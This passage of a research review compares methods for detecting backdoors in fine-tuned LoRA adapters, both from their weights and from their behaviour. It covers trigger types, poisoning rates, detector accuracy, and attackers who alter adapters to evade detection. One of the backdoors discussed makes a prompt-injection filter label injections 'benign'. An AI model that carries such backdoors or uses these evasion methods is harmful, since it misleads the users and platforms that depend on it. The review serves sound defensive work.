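The way the array shrinks matters a great deal. In one test, the standard design had an accuracy of 98.3% and an AUROC of 0.996. When Sun and colleagues replaced the convolutional layer with one that simply averages neighbouring weights, accuracy fell to 50%, which is no better than guessing, and AUROC to 0.742. Keeping the largest weight in each neighbourhood gave an accuracy of 89.3%. This suggests that the useful signal is in fine detail that averaging wipes out. (An AUROC of 0.742 is well above chance, so the averaging version also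 had a badly placed threshold.)

It isn't clear what that detail is. Sun and colleagues plotted the query corrections of RoBERTa adapters in two dimensions and found that clean and backdoored adapters formed partly separate groups in each layer. The plot does not explain why the groups differ, and they leave a fuller explanation to future research.

The network accepts only one size of array, so a base model with different dimensions needs its own classifier. Training one requires making a set of labelled adapters, including backdoored ones, but the set can be small. On one Llama-2-7B data set, 100 adapters were enough for 97% accuracy, and 200 for 100%.

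### The adapters in PADBench

To train and test PEFTGuard, Sun and colleagues built PADBench, a collection of 13,300 adapters. According to its published inventory, 5,900 are clean and 7,400 are backdoored. They cover nine base models, five PEFT methods (LoRA, QLoRA, DoRA, LoRA+ and AdaLoRA) and ranks from 8 to 2048. The poisoning rate is always 5%.

Two of the tasks, classifying news items by topic (the AG News data set) and film reviews as positive or negative (IMDB), use triggers from four existing attacks. RIPPLES inserts a rare word, InsertSent inserts a fixed sentence, Syntactic rewrites the text with a particular sentence structure, and StyleBkd rewrites it in biblical style. Average attack success rates were between 92.7% and 99.8%, and accuracy on inputs without triggers stayed within about one percentage point of that of clean adapters.

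PADBench is less varied than its size suggests. About 8,300 of its adapters, or 62%, come from a single instruction-following data set in which the trigger is a sentence mentioning a football club. These adapters differ in base model, rank, PEFT method and the matrices they adapt, but share the same basic attack. Most adapters in the collection also have a rank of 256, whereas Lelle's mostly had a rank of 16.

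A PEFTGuard classifier trained on AdaLoRA adapters told backdoored ones from clean ones with 100% accuracy, even though the adapters labelled as backdoored had an average attack success rate of only 11.2%. Sun and colleagues deliberately included weak backdoors because even an occasional toxic answer is a risk. The result is impressive in one way, since running these adapters with the trigger might well have failed to reveal the backdoors.

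This also leaves it unclear whether the classifier detects the link between a trigger and an answer or just the presence of toxic answers in the training data. Adapters trained on the same toxic answers without a consistent trigger would help to separate these explanations, but PADBench lists only clean and backdoored adapters. The difference may not matter much to a platform that wants to keep out anything trained on toxic text, but it would matter for a backdoor whose output looks harmless, such as the answer "benign" in Lelle's filter.

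### PEFTGuard's results

Sun and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each combination of data set and attack. They used 80% of the adapters for training, including a small validation set, and kept 20% for testing. Each test set had about 100 adapters, half of them clean. The table gives the accuracy on Llama-2-7B adapters, averaged over three training runs.

| Attack | Trigger | News topics (AG News) | Film reviews (IMDB) |
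|---|---|---|---|
| RIPPLES | Rare word | 100% | 100% |
| InsertSent | Fixed sentence | 98.3% | 99.3% |
| Syntactic | Sentence structure | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| StyleBkd | Biblical style | 100% | 99.7% |

Accuracy was 100% on a question-answering data set and two instruction-following data sets. With about 100 test adapters, each mistake lowers accuracy by about one percentage point, so even the lowest figure in the table means only one or two mistakes per run. The detector did equally well on triggers with no fixed wording. Searching for suspicious words or phrases would not reveal a trigger that consists of a text's style, but a weight-based detector doesn't use the text.

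Further tests on the football-club data set covered the other PEFT methods and base models, again with a classifier trained for each. Accuracy ranged from 98.0% to 100% across the five PEFT methods and from 98.3% to 100% across seven language models. It was 100% whichever attention matrices the adapters changed. The tests did not cover adapters that change the MLP blocks, where Lelle found the strongest effects of a backdoor.

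Sun and colleagues also compared PEFTGuard with four older detectors that run the model. T-Miner tries to generate text that contains the trigger. AttenTD inserts candidate trigger words and looks for abnormal attention to them, and PICCOLO searches for words that the model is unusually sensitive to. MNTD learns a set of test inputs together with a classifier that reads the model's internal responses to them.

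| Detector | Accuracy, film reviews (RoBERTa) | Accuracy, instruction following (Llama-2-7B) |
|---|---|---|
| T-Miner | 50% | Not applicable |
| AttenTD | 50% | Not applicable |
| PICCOLO | 76% | Not applicable |
| MNTD | 88% | 51% |
| PEFTGuard | 99% | 100% |

(The paper's text gives 98.3% for PEFTGuard on film reviews, where its table has 99%.)

T-Miner, AttenTD and PICCOLO do not suit instruction following because they need a model that chooses among a few labels. T-Miner and AttenTD were also a poor fit for the film-review test, because T-Miner was designed for an older type of network and AttenTD tries single words, whereas the trigger was a whole sentence. MNTD is the fairest comparison, since it too learns from examples, and its 51% accuracy on the instruction-following task is practically chance. A model that writes free text can respond to a test input in a great many ways, which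 probably makes an abnormal response harder to recognise.

PEFTGuard had a big advantage in this comparison because it was trained on hundreds of adapters with the same backdoor it later had to find. A defender facing a new trigger would have no such collection, so the results in the table reflect access to labelled examples as well as the information in the weights.

### Twenty statistics in place of a billion weights

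The spectral detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reduces each adapter to 20 numbers. It looks at one layer, the 21st, and computes five statistics for the correction to each of the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output):

- the largest singular value
- the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries and measures overall size
- concentration
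- entropy
- kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest

Finding the singular values takes little computation. B can be written as a matrix with perpendicular columns of length 1 times a small r by r matrix, and A as another r by r matrix times a matrix with perpendicular rows of length 1. The matrices with perpendicular columns or rows do not affect how far the correction stretches anything, so the nonzero singular values of BA are the same as those of the product of the two small matrices. At rank 16, that product is a 16 by 16 matrix, whereas the full correction can have thousands of rows. Kurtosis is the only statistic that requires the full correction.

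The detector puts the 20 statistics on a common scale and combines them by logistic regression, which multiplies each statistic by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. It sets the threshold using a validation set of labelled adapters. If every backdoored adapter scores higher than every clean one, the threshold goes a quarter of the way up from the highest clean score to the lowest backdoored score. If the two groups overlap, the detector picks the threshold that maximizes the difference between the share of backdoored adapters caught and the false positive rate.

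This work has two versions with different results. The first, *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, reported 97% accuracy and a false positive rate below 2% on one model, Llama-3.2-3B. Its collection had 400 clean adapters and 100 poisoned ones. Labeling every adapter clean would therefore be 80% accurate, so 97% is less impressive than it would be on a balanced test. According to *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026), the first version also merged the corrections to the attention matrices before computing its statistics.

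The later version keeps the four matrices separate and uses a different detector for each of three model families (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B). Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calibrated each detector on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, then tested it on another 50 of each. All three were 100% accurate.

### Which statistics carry the signal

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested how well each statistic alone could separate the calibration adapters. The table gives the AUROC for each statistic, averaged over the four matrices.

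| Statistic | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Concentration | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Entropy | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Kurtosis | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

The most informative statistic was concentration for Qwen (by a small margin), kurtosis for Llama and entropy for Gemma. The trained Qwen detector relied mainly on the value matrix, the Gemma detector on the query and value matrices, and the Llama detector on the query, key and output matrices.

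These figures ignore whether backdoored adapters score higher or lower than clean ones, so an AUROC of 0.2 counts as 0.8. The paper does this because a backdoor may raise a statistic in one model and lower it in another. The logistic regression can learn which applies to each model. But a reversal would be hard to explain if backdoors always concentrated a correction in a few directions, because concentration should then rise with poisoning in every model.

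Lelle found almost the opposite pattern in 34 adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, where statistics based on the size of the corrections worked best. The best was the standard deviation of the Frobenius norm, adjusted for each matrix's dimensions, across an adapter's 196 corrections, with an AUROC of 1.000. Measures of concentration had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.64, close to chance. Entropy in the MLP corrections did better, at 0.917, and was lower in poisoned adapters, as the few-directions explanation predicts. Lelle nevertheless concludes that the results decisively reject that explanation.

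The studies may disagree because they used different kinds of clean adapters. Lelle's were all trained for the same task in the same way, so a 2% or 3% increase in the size of the MLP corrections stood out. Those of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues were trained for eight different tasks, from mathematics to programming, and corrections for different tasks could easily differ in size by much more, in which case shape might distinguish backdoored adapters better than size. The studies also examined different parts of the adapters, since the spectral detector ignores the MLP blocks.

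Lelle's perfect result is also weaker than it sounds. Only four of the 34 adapters were clean, which is too few to estimate a false positive rate, and Lelle chose the detection threshold after seeing the scores. The clean adapters' values ranged from 1.024 to 1.052 (in units of one ten-thousandth), and the lowest value for a poisoned adapter was 1.062. The gap between the groups is therefore about a third as wide as the clean adapters' range, so one more clean adapter could have closed it. The preprint describes the gap as about ten times as wide as that range.

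### The limits of tests on familiar attacks

All these tests used new adapters, but with attacks the detector had seen in training. Its success shows that it had not merely memorised individual files, and is good evidence that poisoning changes the weights in a consistent way, at least when the rest of the training stays much the same. A platform that had caught one malicious publisher could therefore make its own adapters with the same trigger and train a detector to find the publisher's other uploads.

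Such tests are much less informative about adapters from unknown sources. A classifier can use any difference between the clean and backdoored adapters it was trained on, including ones unrelated to backdoors in general. In PEFTGuard's film-review tests, every clean adapter judged film reviews and had a rank of 256. The tests therefore do not measure how often the classifier would raise a false alarm on a clean adapter for translation, or on one trained for ten times as long.

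The clean adapters in the spectral detector's benchmark are more varied, but less so in the test set than in the calibration set. The paper's abstract mentions code and classification among the test tasks, but its inventory lists test adapters only for instruction following, mathematics and question answering. The inventory gives tasks for the clean adapters but only triggers and poisoning rates for the poisoned ones, so readers can't check whether the detector partly distinguishes tasks rather than clean adapters from poisoned ones. All the backdoors in both sets used a rare token or a short phrase as the trigger.

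These adapters also seem to have contained corrections in layer 21 alone, since the paper contrasts "the finetuned layer" with the others. If so, the whole backdoor was in the four matrices that the detector examined. Most adapters spread their corrections over every layer, which could leave a much fainter trace in each. The choice of layer made a large difference in the paper's own experiments. On a combined measure of how well clean and poisoned adapters separated, from 0 to 1, layer 3 scored 0.27, layer 9 scored 0.07 and layer 21 scored 0.79. Changing the rank at layer 21 mattered less, with scores from 0.61 at rank 8 to 0.79 at rank 16.

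Fifty clean test adapters are also too few for a large platform. A detector that raises no false alarms on them could still wrongly flag nearly 6% of clean adapters in general, at the 95% confidence level. A larger test of the same kind would measure the false positive rate more precisely, but it would not help someone who doesn't know which trigger to expect, because Pitzalis and colleagues found that strong results on known attacks need not carry over to new ones.

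## How weight-based detectors fare on unfamiliar attacks, models and modalities

A platform that screens adapters can't know in advance which trigger an attacker will choose, which base model the adapter will be for, or whether that model will take images. Weight-based detectors often still rank unfamiliar backdoored adapters as more suspicious than clean ones, but their thresholds tend to stop working, and in some tests the ranking was reversed. For models that take images, the only published tests used a pixel patch and a fixed phrase as triggers.

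### From one text attack to another

Sun and colleagues trained a separate PEFTGuard classifier for each of four attacks on the news-topic task, then tested each classifier on the other three. The table gives accuracy, with AUROC in brackets.

| Attack in training | RIPPLES (rare word) | InsertSent (fixed sentence) | Syntactic (sentence structure) | StyleBkd (biblical style) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
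| RIPPLES | 100% (1.000) | 50% (0.670) | 50% (0.722) | 50% (0.662) |
| InsertSent | 54% (0.851) | 98% (0.996) | 54% (0.892) | 64% (0.965) |
| Syntactic | 57% (0.828) | 61% (0.845) | 99% (0.998) | 95% (0.986) |
| StyleBkd | 50% (0.795) | 50% (0.718) | 50% (0.849) | 100% (1.000) |

Half of the test adapters were clean, so guessing would be 50% accurate. Only one of the 12 transfers, from Syntactic to StyleBkd, did much better. In six transfers, accuracy was exactly 50%, which suggests that the classifier gave every adapter the same label. PADBench uses the same clean adapters for all four attacks, so the classifiers probably recognised those correctly and labelled the adapters with unfamiliar backdoors clean too.

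The AUROCs are much better than the accuracies. The classifier trained on InsertSent had an AUROC of 0.965 on StyleBkd, but most of the backdoored adapters scored below its threshold. A platform could lower the threshold until the classifier flagged a tolerable share of known clean adapters. The classifier would then catch many of these backdoors, but might also flag clean adapters for unfamiliar tasks.

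Sun and colleagues made two changes to improve accuracy. Supervised contrastive learning trains the network to represent adapters similarly if they have the same label and differently if they don't. Model fusion averages the weights of three classifiers trained on the same data. With both changes and three attacks in the training data, accuracy was between 93% and 100% on those three attacks and between 90% and 95% on the fourth.

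They tested the contribution of each change with Syntactic as the unfamiliar attack:

| Attacks in training | Contrastive learning | Fusion | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIPPLES, InsertSent | Yes | Yes | 50% | 0.815 |
| RIPPLES, StyleBkd | Yes | Yes | 57% | 0.971 |
| InsertSent, StyleBkd | Yes | Yes | 59% | 0.973 |
| All three | Yes | No | 68% | 0.972 |
| All three | No | Yes | 74% | 0.936 |
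| All three | Yes | Yes | 91% | 0.993 |

Several versions already ranked the adapters well but had low accuracy, so most of the final gain came from a better-placed threshold. It isn't clear why these changes improved the threshold so much, or whether they would on a different task.

Changing the adapter's rank reduced accuracy far less than changing the attack. A classifier trained on rank-256 adapters was 96% to 100% accurate on adapters with ranks from 8 to 2048, as long as the attack stayed the same.

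### Z-PEFT's summary of each attention head

Pitzalis and colleagues designed their detector, Z-PEFT, for attacks that are missing from its training data. They published it in August 2026. An attention block contains parallel units called heads (32 per layer in Llama-2-7B), and each head has its own rows in the query and value matrices. Z-PEFT works as follows:

1. In every layer, split the correction to the query matrix into one block of rows per head. Do the same for the value matrix and for the sum of the two corrections.
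2. Find the singular values of each block.
3. Describe each block by 16 numbers, which are its eight largest singular values and eight summary statistics.
4. Combine all these numbers by logistic regression into a single score.

Some of the summary statistics, such as entropy and concentration, also appear in the spectral detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. Two others estimate how many directions a correction uses:

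- stable rank = (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) / σ₁²
- effective rank = e raised to the power of the entropy

A correction with singular values 4, 3, 2 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.9 and an effective rank of 3.6. If the values are 9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the stable rank falls to 1.0 and the effective rank to 1.5.

For Llama-2-7B, Z-PEFT reduces an adapter to 32 × 3 × 32 × 16 = 49,152 numbers, compared with 1.07 billion in PEFTGuard's array and 20 for the spectral detector. Pitzalis and colleagues expected a backdoor to change some heads much more than others, a difference that a summary of the whole matrix could hide. They also expected a classifier given only singular values to be less likely to memorise the details of one attack.

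### Testing the comparison between detectors

Pitzalis and colleagues trained each detector on three of the news-topic attacks and tested it on the fourth. The table's last column adds the results Sun and colleagues reported for PEFTGuard with contrastive learning and fusion. All figures are AUROCs.

| Unfamiliar attack | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard, 24-hour limit | Spectral detector | PEFTGuard, contrastive learning and fusion |
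|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.366 | 0.922 |
| RIPPLES | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.445 | 0.946 |
| Syntactic | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.460 | 0.993 |
| StyleBkd | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.602 | 0.989 |
| Average | 0.943 | 0.840 | 0.468 | 0.963 |

Z-PEFT easily beat the other two detectors in the experiment, but the setup put both of them at a disadvantage. PEFTGuard's arrays for 850 training adapters would have needed 3.3 TiB of memory. Pitzalis and colleagues therefore loaded the adapters from disk during training and stopped after 24 hours, before the classifier had completed three passes through the data. On each of the four attacks, the resulting classifier did worse than the best classifier Sun and colleagues had trained on just one other attack. Training on three attacks should normally work better than training on one, so this version of PEFTGuard was probably undertrained.

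The fused version matched or beat Z-PEFT on three of the four attacks. The two teams may have split the adapters differently, so small differences mean little, and there is no good evidence that Z-PEFT is more accurate than PEFTGuard at its best. Z-PEFT's advantage is speed. It took 31 minutes to train, and checking the test adapters took 14 minutes, compared with 73 minutes for PEFTGuard.

The spectral detector's results are weak evidence about transfer, because it failed on familiar attacks too. When Pitzalis and colleagues trained and tested it on the same attack, its AUROC was 0.45 for RIPPLES, 0.41 for Syntactic and 0.64 for StyleBkd. They describe the detector's first version, which uses five statistics, while the later version uses 20. The later version needs separate corrections for four attention matrices, but they say PADBench supplies only the query and value weights. PADBench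 adapters also change every layer, which may leave a fainter trace in the one layer the detector examines.

In another experiment, Pitzalis and colleagues trained on one attack at a time and tested on the others. Over the 12 transfers, the average AUROC was 0.872 for Z-PEFT, 0.815 for PEFTGuard and 0.479 for the spectral detector. They took PEFTGuard's figures from the earlier paper but appear to have swapped the training and test attacks, which doesn't affect the averages. When the swap is corrected, Z-PEFT still scores higher in eight of the 12 comparisons, though not the same eight.

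Z-PEFT's accuracy figures are less useful than its AUROCs because Pitzalis and colleagues set its threshold using the true number of backdoored adapters in the test set, which a platform wouldn't know. They acknowledge that a real user would have to set the threshold another way.

### Unfamiliar data sets and PEFT methods

A platform will receive adapters of many kinds, so Pitzalis and colleagues also trained Z-PEFT on a mixture of data sets, attacks, PEFT methods and ranks, leaving out one configuration at a time. AUROC on the held-out configurations was between 0.878 and 0.998 for the four news-topic attacks, but only 0.635 for Alpaca, an instruction-following data set where the attack used a single odd word to trigger toxic answers.

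The poor result on Alpaca suggests that Z-PEFT had not mainly learned to detect toxic answers. Its training mixture contained many adapters that also produced toxic answers, but with a different trigger, the sentence about a football club. When the training data did include Alpaca adapters, Z-PEFT's AUROC on new ones was 1.000, so the weights contained a clear signal that it had not learned to use from the other attacks.

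A broader training set did not always help. On held-out football-club adapters of rank 256, Z-PEFT had an AUROC of 0.9999 when trained only on other ranks of the same attack, but 0.887 when trained on the mixture, which also included other ranks of that attack.

The worst failure was on AdaLoRA, a PEFT method that divides a rank budget among the matrices during training. When Pitzalis and colleagues trained Z-PEFT on the other four methods and tested it on AdaLoRA, the AUROC was 0.263. On each of the other methods it was at least 0.992.

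An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank clean adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones. Given one backdoored and one clean AdaLoRA adapter chosen at random, Z-PEFT will give the clean one the higher suspicion score about 74% of the time. PEFTGuard, trained on LoRA and tested on AdaLoRA, had an AUROC of 0.000, so it scored every clean adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one. Its accuracy was 50%, which means that all the scores fell on the same side of the threshold.

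Reversing PEFTGuard's scores would have ranked the AdaLoRA adapters perfectly. But a defender would need labelled AdaLoRA adapters to discover this, and could use those to train a detector instead. Both detectors classified AdaLoRA adapters perfectly after being trained on them.

Both teams suggest that AdaLoRA's changing ranks alter the trace a backdoor leaves. A low rank alone can't explain the reversal, because the LoRA+ adapters in PADBench also had a rank of 8 and both detectors worked well on them. The reversal may also have occurred because the AdaLoRA backdoors were barely effective. In either case, a platform that applied either detector to every upload could treat an unfamiliar PEFT method as safe without good reason.

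### Larger models and different ranks

PEFTGuard needs a new classifier for each size of base model, but the single statistics Lelle used are easier to compare across models. The standard deviation of the corrections' sizes across an adapter's matrices separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, but its AUROC fell to 0.645 on the 7B model from the same family. The table compares this measure with two simpler statistics.

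| Statistic | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the corrections' sizes | 1.000 | 0.645 | 0.556 |
| Average size, all matrices | 0.983 | 0.684 | 1.000 |
| Average size, MLP matrices | 0.992 | 0.697 | 1.000 |
| Adapters tested (clean, poisoned) | 4, 30 | 4, 19 | 3, 3 |

Of the 19 statistics Lelle tried on the 7B model, the average size of the MLP corrections worked best. With the threshold set high enough to avoid false alarms on the four clean adapters, it detected only nine of the 19 poisoned adapters.

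On the 7B model, random variation between training runs hid the effect of the poisoned data. Poisoning raised the standard-deviation statistic by only a quarter of its usual spread among clean adapters, compared with about four times that spread on the 1.5B model. Adapters trained with the same random seed had similar values regardless of how much poisoned data they received, while changing the seed could shift the value more than twice as far as changing the amount of poisoned data did. A defender could cancel much of this variation by training a clean adapter with the same seed and data, but someone who downloads an adapter doesn't have either.

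The test on the 7B model was also harder in that six of its 19 poisoned adapters were trained on only three or five poisoned examples, and most of these six had weak backdoors. But weak backdoors do not fully explain the result. The three adapters trained on 15 poisoned examples had an average attack success rate of 96%, yet their average on the statistic was the same as the clean adapters'. Testing more clean adapters would measure the overlap more precisely but could not remove it.

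Lelle emphasises that a different statistic worked on Llama, but the average size of the MLP corrections worked almost perfectly on both small models, and in the same direction. The Llama result is weak evidence by itself, because a useless statistic would perfectly separate three adapters from three others by chance one time in ten.

The detection threshold did not carry over to adapters of other ranks. Lelle trained six more Qwen 1.5B adapters at rank 8 and six at rank 32, with half of each group clean. Within each group, the standard-deviation statistic perfectly separated the backdoored adapters from the clean ones. But the statistic increases with rank, so the threshold set at rank 16 flagged none of the rank-8 adapters and all of the rank-32 ones. A platform could fix this by keeping a threshold for each rank, since an adapter's configuration file normally gives its rank.

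Some researchers think scale is a general problem for weight-based detection. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites Lelle's results alongside the conclusion of TrojAI, a US research programme on backdoor detection, that weight analysis gets much worse on large, complex models. In PADBench, however, Z-PEFT had an AUROC of 0.998 and PEFTGuard was 99.7% accurate on Llama-2-13B adapters with a familiar attack. So the weights of adapters for larger models can contain a strong signal, at least for a classifier that uses many features and has seen the attack before. All these models are small by current standards.

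### Detection without backdoored examples

Khilar's method doesn't train on backdoors, so it doesn't rely on transfer between attacks. It needs only the suspect model, its base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of that base. For each token in the vocabulary, it measures how strongly the change in the early layers' weights acts on that token, then how unusual this value is compared with the clean versions. This comparison is needed because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same directions whatever the task. Without it, the token rankings for two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78.

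Khilar fixed the method before designing the test triggers. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, its top-ranked token was part of the trigger. This is a stricter test of unfamiliar triggers than those of PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT, and a token is more useful than a suspicion score because a defender can test it. But these backdoors were trained by full fine-tuning on a synthetic task. A backdoor in an adapter may change the weights differently, and a trigger that is an object in a photograph has no token of its own for the method to find.

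Another idea is to have a general-purpose AI model read the weights. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) gave frontier language models an ordinary adapter and a backdoored one and asked which was which. The backdoors inserted malicious links or made the model refuse all requests. Neither Astra, an OpenAI model, nor Qwen3.8-27B did better than chance. Astra was right 13 times out of 32 with high reasoning effort and 17 out of 32 with more, and it never identified the trigger word or the hidden behaviour. The models had to read the numbers without writing code to analyse them, so an AI agent that computes the kinds of statistics described above might still detect such backdoors.

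### Adapters for models that take images

Sun and colleagues tested PEFTGuard on two kinds of model that take images, again training a new classifier for each.

| | ViT-base | Qwen2-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Image classifier | Vision-language model |
| Trigger | White square in a corner of the image | Fixed phrase in the question |
| Average attack success | 92.1% | 64.9% |
| Detection accuracy | 99.7% | 99.3% |
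| AUROC | 1.000 | 1.000 |

These results suggest that the method isn't limited to language models, but they provide little evidence about whether it detects triggers in the content of images. The white square is a pixel-patch trigger. In the Qwen2-VL test, the trigger was entirely in the text, so the backdoor could work without using the picture. The training data for both classifiers also included the same attack.

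No published weight-based test appears to cover an adapter with a semantically aligned visual trigger, such as an umbrella in a photograph of a picnic, or one with a mismatch trigger. Weight-based detectors don't examine images, so the ordinary look of an aligned trigger wouldn't directly help it escape detection. But such a trigger might change the weights less. An image encoder already represents common objects, so the adapter may only have to link an existing feature to the attacker's answer, whereas a model may have to learn to recognize a small white square. This is conjecture, and the opposite could be true if distinguishing one object from the rest of a scene takes a larger change.

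Detection also depends on where the adapter sits in the model. PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT examine attention matrices, so neither would detect a backdoor in the connector between the image encoder and the language model unless someone redesigned the detector's input.

### Text triggers with no fixed wording

The closest evidence comes from text triggers that do not depend on particular words, such as biblical style and sentence structure. These resemble semantic visual triggers in one respect, since two texts can both contain the trigger without sharing any words.

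PEFTGuard has mixed results on semantic triggers when it is trained only on fixed words and sentences. The classifier trained on InsertSent had an AUROC of 0.965 on StyleBkd adapters, but the one trained on RIPPLES reached only 0.662. Training on both attacks, with contrastive learning and fusion, gave an AUROC of 0.815 and an accuracy of 50% on Syntactic. Replacing either attack with StyleBkd raised the AUROC to about 0.97. Training on one semantic trigger therefore seems to help a detector recognise another, which would be a reason to include such triggers in the training data of detectors for vision-language adapters.

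The analogy is partial because style and sentence structure are matters of form. Biblical style also has a typical vocabulary, so an adapter might learn to respond to a few old-fashioned words. A trigger based on a prompt's topic is closer to an object in a photograph. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) included such a trigger among the five backdoors planted in Qwen3.5-4B. Most of the models were full fine-tunes or LoRA versions with text triggers, and none used images.

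Petrowitsch and colleagues' most successful method takes the strongest singular directions of the change in weights, as Zhong and Raghunathan did, and estimates which words each direction makes the model more likely to write. In 11 of 12 tests, a word that named the hidden behaviour was among the first ten. The method can work for a topic trigger because it looks for the backdoor's output, which may be a fixed word or subject even when the trigger is not. But they had to choose the target words in advance to score the results. A defender wouldn't know which word to look for, so they present the score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector.

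They also tried to find the trigger from the weights. As a control, they trained a second model on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but with normal answers. The method ranked the trigger just as highly in this harmless model, so it was detecting what the model had learned to pay attention to, whether or not it activated a backdoor. The same problem could be serious for semantic triggers in images, because a harmless adapter for describing street scenes would also learn to respond to buses and umbrellas.

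### Attackers who know about the detector

The attackers in the tests above did nothing to avoid detection. Sun and colleagues also tested whether changing a finished adapter could hide its backdoor from PEFTGuard. Random noise never hid it, even at levels that damaged the adapter. Changes optimised to mislead the detector often did, though the trade-offs varied widely.

In one test, about 65% of the altered adapters evaded detection. Their clean accuracy stayed at 97%, while average attack success fell from nearly 100% to 79%. In another test, all the altered adapters evaded detection and clean accuracy was again 97%, but attack success averaged only 46%. Some other changes ruined the adapter for ordinary use.

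In several tests, evading detection weakened only the backdoor, which users would not notice, so Sun and colleagues' conclusion that evasion significantly degrades the model's performance is too reassuring. Results also varied widely between adapters, which the averages don't show. Where all the adapters evaded detection, the standard deviation of attack success was 48 percentage points, almost the largest possible for an average of 46%, so nearly half of them had probably kept a backdoor that worked almost every time. However, the tests assumed that the attacker had access to the detector's training data, so a platform that kept this data private might be harder to deceive.

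Pitzalis and colleagues did not test Z-PEFT against an attacker who knew about the detector, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assumed that the attacker did not know about theirs. Khilar found that an attacker who took the published statistic into account could defeat it without weakening the backdoor. None of the methods that Petrowitsch and colleagues compared withstood every form of evasion they tried. At the NDSS 2026 security conference, Chen, Sun and colleagues presented a backdoor attack on LoRA adapters that resisted existing defences better than earlier attacks.

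## Running a suspect adapter: behavioural tests and repair

A threshold that separates clean from backdoored weights on one base model often fails on another. Users willing to run the adapter can examine its answers instead. Lelle's behavioural detector does this, and a single threshold worked on three base models. But it needs test phrases fairly close to the trigger, which the user doesn't know. Users can also try to repair a suspect adapter, or block suspicious prompts while it runs. Some repairs have removed nearly all of a backdoor, while others did nothing or made the model less safe.

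### Testing an adapter with candidate phrases

Lelle built the detector for the prompt-injection filters from the poisoning experiments, which label each message "injection" or "benign". It works as follows:

1. Collect phrases that an attacker might use as a trigger.
2. Put each phrase in front of 60 known injections and record the share that the filter labels "benign".
3. Summarise these shares in two statistics.

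If r₁ to rₘ are the shares for m phrases, the statistics are:

- average attack rate = (r₁ + … + rₘ) / m
- outlier gap = the largest r − the average attack rate

The gap is better than the average at catching narrow backdoors, which respond to only a few phrases. If one phrase out of 21 works on half the injections and the others never work, the average is only 2.4%, but the gap is 47.6 percentage points. The average is better at catching very broad backdoors. If all 21 phrases worked 90% of the time, no phrase would stand out, so the gap would be zero, but the average would be 90%.

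Lelle's main set of 21 phrases consisted of the trigger, five other citations from the same series of standards, five citations of other organisations' standards, five rare phrases and five claims of authority. The table shows the results for six adapters.

| Poisoned examples | Most effective phrase | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0% | 0.02 |
| 5 | 2% | 0% | 0.02 |
| 15 | 28% | 7% | 0.21 |
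| 20 | 53% | 9% | 0.44 |
| 25 | 100% | 30% | 0.70 |
| 50 | 100% | 32% | 0.68 |

The adapter with five poisoned examples looked clean because its backdoor did not work. The average rose sharply at 25 examples, when the backdoor began to respond to the whole series of standards. The gap stayed large even then, because most of the 21 phrases still had little effect. No backdoor in these tests responded to nearly everything, which is the case where only the average would detect it.

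### When the phrases miss the trigger

A real user's list would probably not include the trigger, so Lelle removed phrases from the set and tested the detector on 34 adapters, four of them clean and 30 trained on data with 15 to 24 poisoned examples. Lelle set the threshold for each statistic at the highest score among the clean adapters.

| Phrases in the test | Gap: AUROC | Gap: caught | Average: AUROC | Average: caught |
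|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 | 1.000 | 30 of 30 | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |
| Without the trigger (20) | 1.000 | 30 of 30 | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |
| Without the whole series (15) | 0.908 | 25 of 30 (83%) | 0.925 | 26 of 30 (87%) |

Removing the trigger made no difference, because the other citations from the series also activated the backdoor. When the whole series was removed, the detector missed some adapters with 15 to 19 poisoned examples, but none with 20 or more. It still caught the stronger backdoors because other organisations' standards weakly activated them. Lelle lists six adapters that at least one statistic missed, which implies that both statistics missed only three.

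The weight-based statistic that Lelle used on this base model caught all six. A detector that flagged an adapter when either its behaviour or its weights looked suspicious would therefore have classified all 34 adapters correctly, whatever the phrases. On the 7B model, where the weights gave little information, combining the two would have done no better than the behavioural test alone.

The detector did much worse on the second trigger, the longer phrase in ordinary English. When the test set included the trigger or close variants, the three backdoored adapters had gaps between 0.64 and 0.83. Without them, the gaps were 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, while a clean adapter had a gap of 0.029. The average worked a little better, at 0.8%, 1.4% and 1.9% for the backdoored adapters and 0.4% for the clean one. With the 0.8% threshold from the earlier tests, the average caught two of the three backdoored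 adapters, and the third was exactly at the threshold.

This backdoor had no wider family of trigger phrases that the tests could hit by chance. The 83% to 87% detection rate therefore applies to a trigger that happened to have distantly related phrases in the test set, and is not a general estimate for unknown triggers.

### Why the threshold carried over to other models

Lelle applied the gap threshold of 0.025 from Qwen 1.5B unchanged to the other two base models. The test set included other phrases from the trigger's series, but not the trigger itself.

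| Base model | Clean adapter's gap | Backdoored adapters' gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.016 (one adapter) | 0.382 to 0.847 (six adapters) |
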